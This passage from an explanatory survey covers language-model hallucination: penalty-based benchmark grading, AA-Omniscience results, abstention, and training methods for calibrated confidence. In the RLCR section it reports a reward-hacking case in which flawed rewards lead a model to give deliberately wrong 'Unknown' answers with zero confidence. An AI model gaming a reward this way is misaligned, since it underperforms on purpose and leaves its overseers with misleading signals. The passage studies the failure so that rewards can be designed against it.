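o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini attempted about 62 percentage points more of the questions but got only 6 points more right, so most of its earlier abstentions had avoided an error.

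### A penalty that sets the confidence threshold

The proposed rule gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold. If an answer has a probability c of being right, its expected score is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only if c, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, while one with a 70% chance has 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

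Confidence here means the chance that the answer is right, which can differ from the probability the model assigns to that answer. A model that splits its probability evenly among three suitable diabetes drugs should therefore answer even at t = 0.9.

Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest also stating the penalty in the question. If the penalty is hidden, a model cannot adjust how often it guesses. They also suggest using questions with stated penalties in mainstream benchmarks instead of separate hallucination tests. In the 2026 paper, they call these "open rubric" questions.

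To test this approach, Kalai and colleagues had four models answer SimpleQA with and without a check in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table gives average scores per question.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Same, with check | Cost of 1 stated | Same, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
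| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the penalty applied, the check improved every score, whether or not the researchers told the models about the penalty, so the penalty alone is enough to make the check worthwhile. Telling the models about the penalty also helped without the check, raising Grok 4's score, for example, from 0.02 to 0.22.

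When models lost 3 or 9 points for each wrong answer, all four scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt included the grading rule. They would have scored higher by never answering.

The check has the same weaknesses as other scores based on agreement between samples. The experiment shows only that new grading rules would stop penalizing one method for reducing errors, not that they would lead developers to train models that hallucinate less.

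### AA-Omniscience and the late 2026 models

Some benchmarks already penalize errors. The largest set of recent results comes from AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis runs. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. It reports two measures besides accuracy:

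net score = percentage right − percentage wrong

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The net score uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. It ranges from −100 to 100, and a model that never answers gets 0.

A model can have the highest accuracy and still have a high hallucination rate. At the benchmark's launch, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Only three models had a net score above zero. Gemini 3 Pro Preview soon took the lead with a net score of 13, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, although its hallucination rate was 88%.

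By September 2026, accuracy had risen a lot. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy so far but hallucinated more than Fable 5, because it attempted more questions. The gain in accuracy offset the increase in hallucinations, so the net score did not change.

In October 2026, the company introduced version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy. The last two rows of the table use this version and show the December standings from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The figures marked "about" come from the formulas above.

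| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | at least 45% | 4% | about 43 or more |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy and net score, but it gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it does not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon, which had no public interface, has one of the two lowest hallucination rates. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy is at least 45% and that its hallucination rate is the lowest among models that reach that level.

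The hallucination rate is easily mistaken for the share of a model's answers that are false. Fable 5.2 is wrong on about 12% of all questions, which is about 13% of its right and wrong answers combined. If Gemini 4 Carbon got 45% right, it would be wrong on only 2.3% of all questions. Models can also lower their rate by declining to answer. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

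The penalty for an error can change which model scores higher. If the penalty were 9 points instead of 1, Fable 5.2's answers would score about −29, while a model that got 45% of questions right and 2.3% wrong would score about 24. This comparison holds only for the answers Fable 5.2 gave, since it might abstain more often if the prompt stated the higher penalty.

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

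Some questions have no answer that a model could learn. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models were little better at abstaining. Training models to reason made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which that training covers.

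This fits the argument about incentives if reasoning training rewards only correct final answers, but the benchmark doesn't test why models behave as they do. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current models.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. In these cases, the model already has the information it needs to abstain, so giving it more facts would not fix the error.

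A question with a false premise calls for a correction rather than a clarifying question or an "I don't know". A grading rule that scores every non-answer the same does not reward choosing the right response. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out errors that depend on what the user meant, which they relate to aleatoric uncertainty.

### Objections to the grading rule

A model can avoid penalties by abstaining too often. In the SimpleQA experiment, for example, the consistency check withheld many of Gemini 3 Pro's right answers. Someone who can easily verify an answer may prefer a doubtful one to none. Under the rule, a model that always abstains scores zero, which limits the benefit of excessive caution, but at high thresholds zero can be the highest score.

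There is also no single correct threshold. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. In the published guidelines for its models, OpenAI ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but does not say by how much. Testing at several stated thresholds avoids having to choose one. But people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so a model could follow stated rules well and still answer too often or too rarely in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues concede that benchmarks without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use.

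Dividing responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out useful partial answers. If someone asks for a birthday, "sometime in autumn" may be true and helpful, but a strict grader could mark it as a failure. This three-way grading also treats a date that is one day off the same as one that is months off.

Finally, a penalty encourages a model to abstain only when the model has some sign that it may be wrong. If a model is 95% confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will answer even at t = 0.9. The penalty lowers its score, but the model can avoid the error only if training improves its knowledge or its estimate of how likely it is to be right.

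## Training models to report their uncertainty

Training can improve a model's estimate of how likely it is to be right by rewarding accurate estimates. Damani, Puri and colleagues trained models to make and state this estimate in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing, as most benchmarks do.

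### A reward for accurate confidence

In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared error is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts.

Suppose an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right. A model that claims a confidence of 1 earns 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, an average of 0.20. If it claims 0.6, it earns 0.84 or −0.36, an average of 0.36. Understating its confidence costs just as much, since a claim of 0.2 also averages 0.20. For an answer with a chance p of being right,

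average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is therefore highest when q = p, where it equals p². Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

Small changes to the reward can remove the incentive to answer correctly. A model can always be perfectly calibrated by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0. Under RLCR, this gets a reward of 0, which is never more than p², the average reward for a calibrated attempt with probability p of being correct. But if the squared error counted double, the calibrated attempt would average p(2p − 1). This is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so a deliberately wrong answer would get a higher reward on hard questions.

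Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on questions with supporting texts, some of which they had removed. The table gives the model's accuracy after training with each of four rewards.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
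| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Squared error counted double | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the faulty rewards, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The damage varied a lot between datasets. Both faulty rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems, while doubling the squared error made hardly any difference on another.

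Kalai and colleagues proposed a penalty rule for benchmarks, and Tan's group proved that averaging this rule over many confidence thresholds, with any positive weights, gives a reward without the flaw. Weighting each threshold t in proportion to 1 − t gives exactly the RLCR reward.

### Results on familiar and new tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both paragraphs. They tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC of the stated confidence. In the third row, the confidence comes from a second model trained on labelled answers.

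| Model | Accuracy, familiar task | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary, with a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on the familiar task. On new tasks, its calibration error was 0.21, which is less than half that of ordinary training but still large. When the researchers sampled several answers to a new-task question with only one right answer, the model's confidences in the different answers often added up to more than 1.

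RLCR improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of answers. On the familiar task, the average token probability of the ordinary model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. But the token probability was poorly calibrated, with an error of 0.36, and its AUROC fell to 0.60 on new tasks.

Training on mathematics gave similar results. The calibration error on mathematics was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with ordinary training. On other tasks, it was 0.25 with RLCR and 0.49 with ordinary training, though accuracy was slightly lower with RLCR (50.9% compared with 52.5%).

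RLCR models also write a short analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence. Skipping the analysis raised the calibration error on the familiar task from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened the response by more than half. Prompting the ordinary model to write such an analysis lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the benefit comes from the reward.

The reward also depends on the grader. Damani's group marked answers to the paragraph questions by exact string match, so the model learned to predict whether its wording would match the reference. Some of the uncertainty it reports may therefore be about phrasing rather than facts.

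### When training does not change the confidence

Later attempts with other models had mixed results. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, applied RLCR to Qwen3 8B. The calibration error fell, but the AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

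*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a similar run with Qwen3 14B on trivia. Over 437 training steps, the average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers had tuned this run only lightly, so it is weak evidence against the method.

Wang and colleagues explain the problem by noting that reinforcement learning can reward only the confidences a model gives during training. Before training, the three models they examined gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. If a model almost never gives a confidence of 0.3, training rarely reinforces that value, even when it would receive a higher reward. The researchers prove that the training signal for each confidence value shrinks in proportion as the model gives that value less often.

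CalibSFT adds a round of ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's correctness (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 responses are correct, the success rate is 0.6, so correct responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones get 0.3. The average target is still 0.6, the same as the success rate. The fine-tuning data contain equal numbers of responses for each target value, so the model also learns to state low confidence. It learns reasoning only from the correct responses. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, CalibSFT improved both calibration and the ranking of answers.

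Damani's group did not need this step for the paragraph questions, possibly because they began with a base model, while Wang's group began with one that already had further training. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### Marking doubt during the reasoning

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares a confidence that the model states at the end with a warning it gives while still reasoning. A confidence stated at the end comes too late to change the answer.

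The reward for the final confidence q is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This is equivalent to the RLCR reward, because 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q². Training lowered the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and raised accuracy slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

For the warning, the model learns to write a special marker whenever a step in its reasoning seems unreliable. The rewards are:

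| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If an answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it. The marker therefore pays when p is below about 0.57. (There is also a penalty for using it more than twice.)

On six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but some of this gain probably comes from formatting. The grader read only the final answer line, which the model completed 58.9% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards.

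The researchers then used the marker to help decide when to search for documents, though a probe on the hidden states made the final decision. This method triggered a search for 88% of the wrong answers, compared with 15% before training. Of the answers that triggered a search, 83% were wrong, which is only moderately higher than the trained model's overall error rate of about 71% across the six sets.

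Guo and colleagues call a wrong answer "epistemic" if its confidence is above 0.5 and "aleatoric" otherwise, which differs from how the rest of this literature uses the terms. Under the usual definitions, a model that gives a wrong birthday with a confidence of 0.3 because it doesn't know the right one has epistemic uncertainty. Guo and colleagues would count that error as aleatoric. They found that epistemic errors fell from 92.4% to 34.9% of all errors. This means that confident errors became hedged ones, not that the model gained knowledge or that the remaining errors came from unclear questions.

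### Why one confidence figure is not enough

When a question has several right answers, as with the diabetes drugs, a model trained to report its confidence can still report high confidence in each one if the grader accepted them all during training. Low confidence is harder to interpret, since a model might state 0.5 because it has forgotten a date or because the question has two readings. Damani and colleagues note that their theory does not distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

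A list of answers with separate confidences gives more information. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, rewards a model for the number of right answers in its list, minus the average squared error of its confidences. For example, confidences of 0.95 for both metformin and a sulfonylurea would mean that both are suitable, while confidences of 0.5 for both 1932 and 1931 would mean that the model does not know which year is right.

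On a medical diagnosis task, lists of three diagnoses contained 0.77 correct ones on average and used 510 tokens, compared with 0.65 and 1,378 tokens for three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer. However, the first diagnosis on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The list also doesn't show whether a confidence of 0.5 comes from missing knowledge or from missing details about the patient.

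### Predicting pairs of answers

Training on different data can separate the two kinds of uncertainty, although Tomov's group proved that no calculation on a model's answer probabilities can. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model on two independent answers to each question. The model predicts the first answer, then is given that answer and predicts the second. If the model has already learned how answers to the question are distributed, the first answer adds no useful information about the second. If it hasn't, the first answer helps it predict the second, so its prediction changes.

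Suppose one model knows that a coin is fair. Another knows that a coin always lands on the same side but not which side. Their predictions for two tosses are:

| | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the coin is fair | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Does not know which side always comes up | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Both models give heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss. After seeing heads, the first model still gives heads 1/2, while the second gives it 1. Johnson and colleagues turn this change into a score for any answer:

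confidence = P(answer) / P(same answer again, after seeing it once)

The score is 1 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the other. At inference time, the model needs only one answer, which it generates itself. It computes that answer's probability twice, the second time as if someone else had already given the same answer.

The division also removes the effect of wording. Johnson's group trained a small model to make true statements about the digits of π in many different wordings. The next table shows three statements about the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned.

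| Statement | Probability at first | After seeing the statement | Confidence | Chance that it is true of a random digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is spelled S-E-V-E-N | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| It is spelled with five letters | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.28 | 0.3 |
| It is an even number | 0.025 | 0.048 | 0.53 | 0.5 |

All three statements have low probabilities, partly because so many other statements are possible. The confidence in each one is still close to the chance that it is true.

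### What the method guarantees

The guarantees require the model to be calibrated on pairs, so that the pairs it gives a probability of 1/4 occur a quarter of the time. Johnson and colleagues then prove that

share of answers that are false ≤ 1 − average confidence

A system that answers only when the confidence is at least 0.95 would therefore give false answers at most 5% of the time. "False" here means an answer that the source of the training data would never give. If the experts who supplied the answers share a misconception, the method treats it as true.

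A second result estimates how far the model's probability for an answer is from the true one. The average squared gap equals

P(answer) × [P(same answer again) − P(answer)]

This is 0 for the fair coin and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 for the other, whose true probability of heads is either 0 or 1.

The researchers tested this estimate by having models predict what share of people would choose each label for small images, each labelled by more than 50 people. An ensemble of eight networks estimated an average squared gap of 0.014, but the true gap was 0.053. On a harder version with scrambled images, it still estimated 0.014, but the true gap was 0.148. The best model trained on pairs estimated 0.054 and 0.153 on the two versions, close to its true gaps of 0.052 and 0.150. This is strong evidence that training on pairs can reveal ignorance that an ensemble misses, at least for images.

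The evidence for language is weaker. The π model had only 19 million parameters, and the study did not test a general-purpose language model. The π model's rate of false statements was usually below the bound, and filtering by the new confidence worked at least as well as filtering by the size of semantic clusters. But calibration over pairs of whole sentences is difficult, and some confidences were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. A few malformed statements scored around 10,000.

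### From pairs to larger groups

Two answers per question show how much the true probabilities vary between questions that look alike to the model, but not the full distribution of those probabilities. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of answers, k.

Their example is a model that gives a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast. All the X-rays with this prediction might be ambiguous, or half might clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't. With one doctor's opinion per X-ray, the data look the same in both cases. With two opinions, the doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous X-rays and none of the clear ones.

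The model predicts a mixture of probabilities instead of a single one. For example, it can predict that all the X-rays have a probability of 50%, or that half have a probability of 0% and half have a probability of 100%. The model is higher-order calibrated if this mixture matches the distribution of true probabilities among the X-rays that receive the same prediction. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the terms in the usual ensemble formula then measure real quantities. The average entropy equals the true aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over those X-rays, and the mutual information equals the average KL divergence between the true distributions and the model's overall prediction. The two definitions of epistemic uncertainty therefore agree on average.

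Two answers per question are enough to measure spread as the chance that two answers differ, but measuring it as entropy in nats takes more. One procedure also needs a number of examples that grows with the number of possible answers to the power k, so ten possible labels and k = 3 give a factor of 1,000. That may be manageable for the image labels used in the experiments, but free-form text would first need a way to group answers by meaning.

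### The need for independent answers

Most training data contain only one answer per question, and sometimes only one can exist, as with a patient's outcome. Ahdritz and colleagues argue that this limit is inherent, because a model that cannot tell two groups of cases apart cannot learn from single labels that the groups differ.

Web text contains repeated answers to common questions, but they are often copies of each other, so two pages with the same mistake would look like two experts who agree. Another option is to sample many answers from a larger model, but a smaller model trained on them would learn how far it is from the larger model, not from the truth. Paying several people to answer each question is the most reliable option. Johnson's group suggests collecting pairs of answers only for fine-tuning, which would need far less data than pretraining.

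Even good pairs of answers do not separate output variability from input ambiguity. Two people's answers can differ because the question has several right answers or because they interpreted an unclear question differently.

Where several labels are available, separating missing knowledge from ambiguity can help route questions. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* uses higher-order predictors to decide when to pass a question to a more expensive model or a human expert. It avoids passing on inherently ambiguous questions, which the expert could not resolve either.

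### Training on facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning can also create errors if the training answers contain facts the model has not learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. They asked the base model each question with ten different prompts. A fact was "highly known" if the model's most probable answer was always right, "maybe known" if it was sometimes right, and "weakly known" if only random sampling ever produced the right answer. The rest were "unknown". The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each kind of fact and tested the copies on other questions.

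| Facts used for fine-tuning | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy, full training | Accuracy on highly known facts, full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

The model learned unknown facts slowly, and most of the damage came late in training, once it had learned them. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of this damage. Training on facts the model sometimes got wrong worked better than training on the facts it knew best, because it taught the model to handle similar facts in the test.

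The last column suggests that the model lost access to facts it used to answer correctly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats the effect as forgetting, and measures it on highly known facts kept out of the training set. There may be other causes too. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier findings that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, and that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions in the style of the unfamiliar training examples. If so, a model trained on confident answers to questions beyond its knowledge may learn to answer such questions confidently.

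According to *Stick to What You Know* (2026), controlled studies have since found the same effect in long texts and in the individual claims of ordinary instruction data. The remedies it lists include replacing human-written answers with the base model's own text, filtering out claims with high uncertainty, and teaching the missing facts through further pretraining before fine-tuning. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares human-written with model-generated training documents and reports that filtering by the model's internal beliefs can improve factuality.

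Filters based on the model's beliefs also miss confident errors. They could keep a false claim in model-generated training text and remove the correct claim from human-written text.
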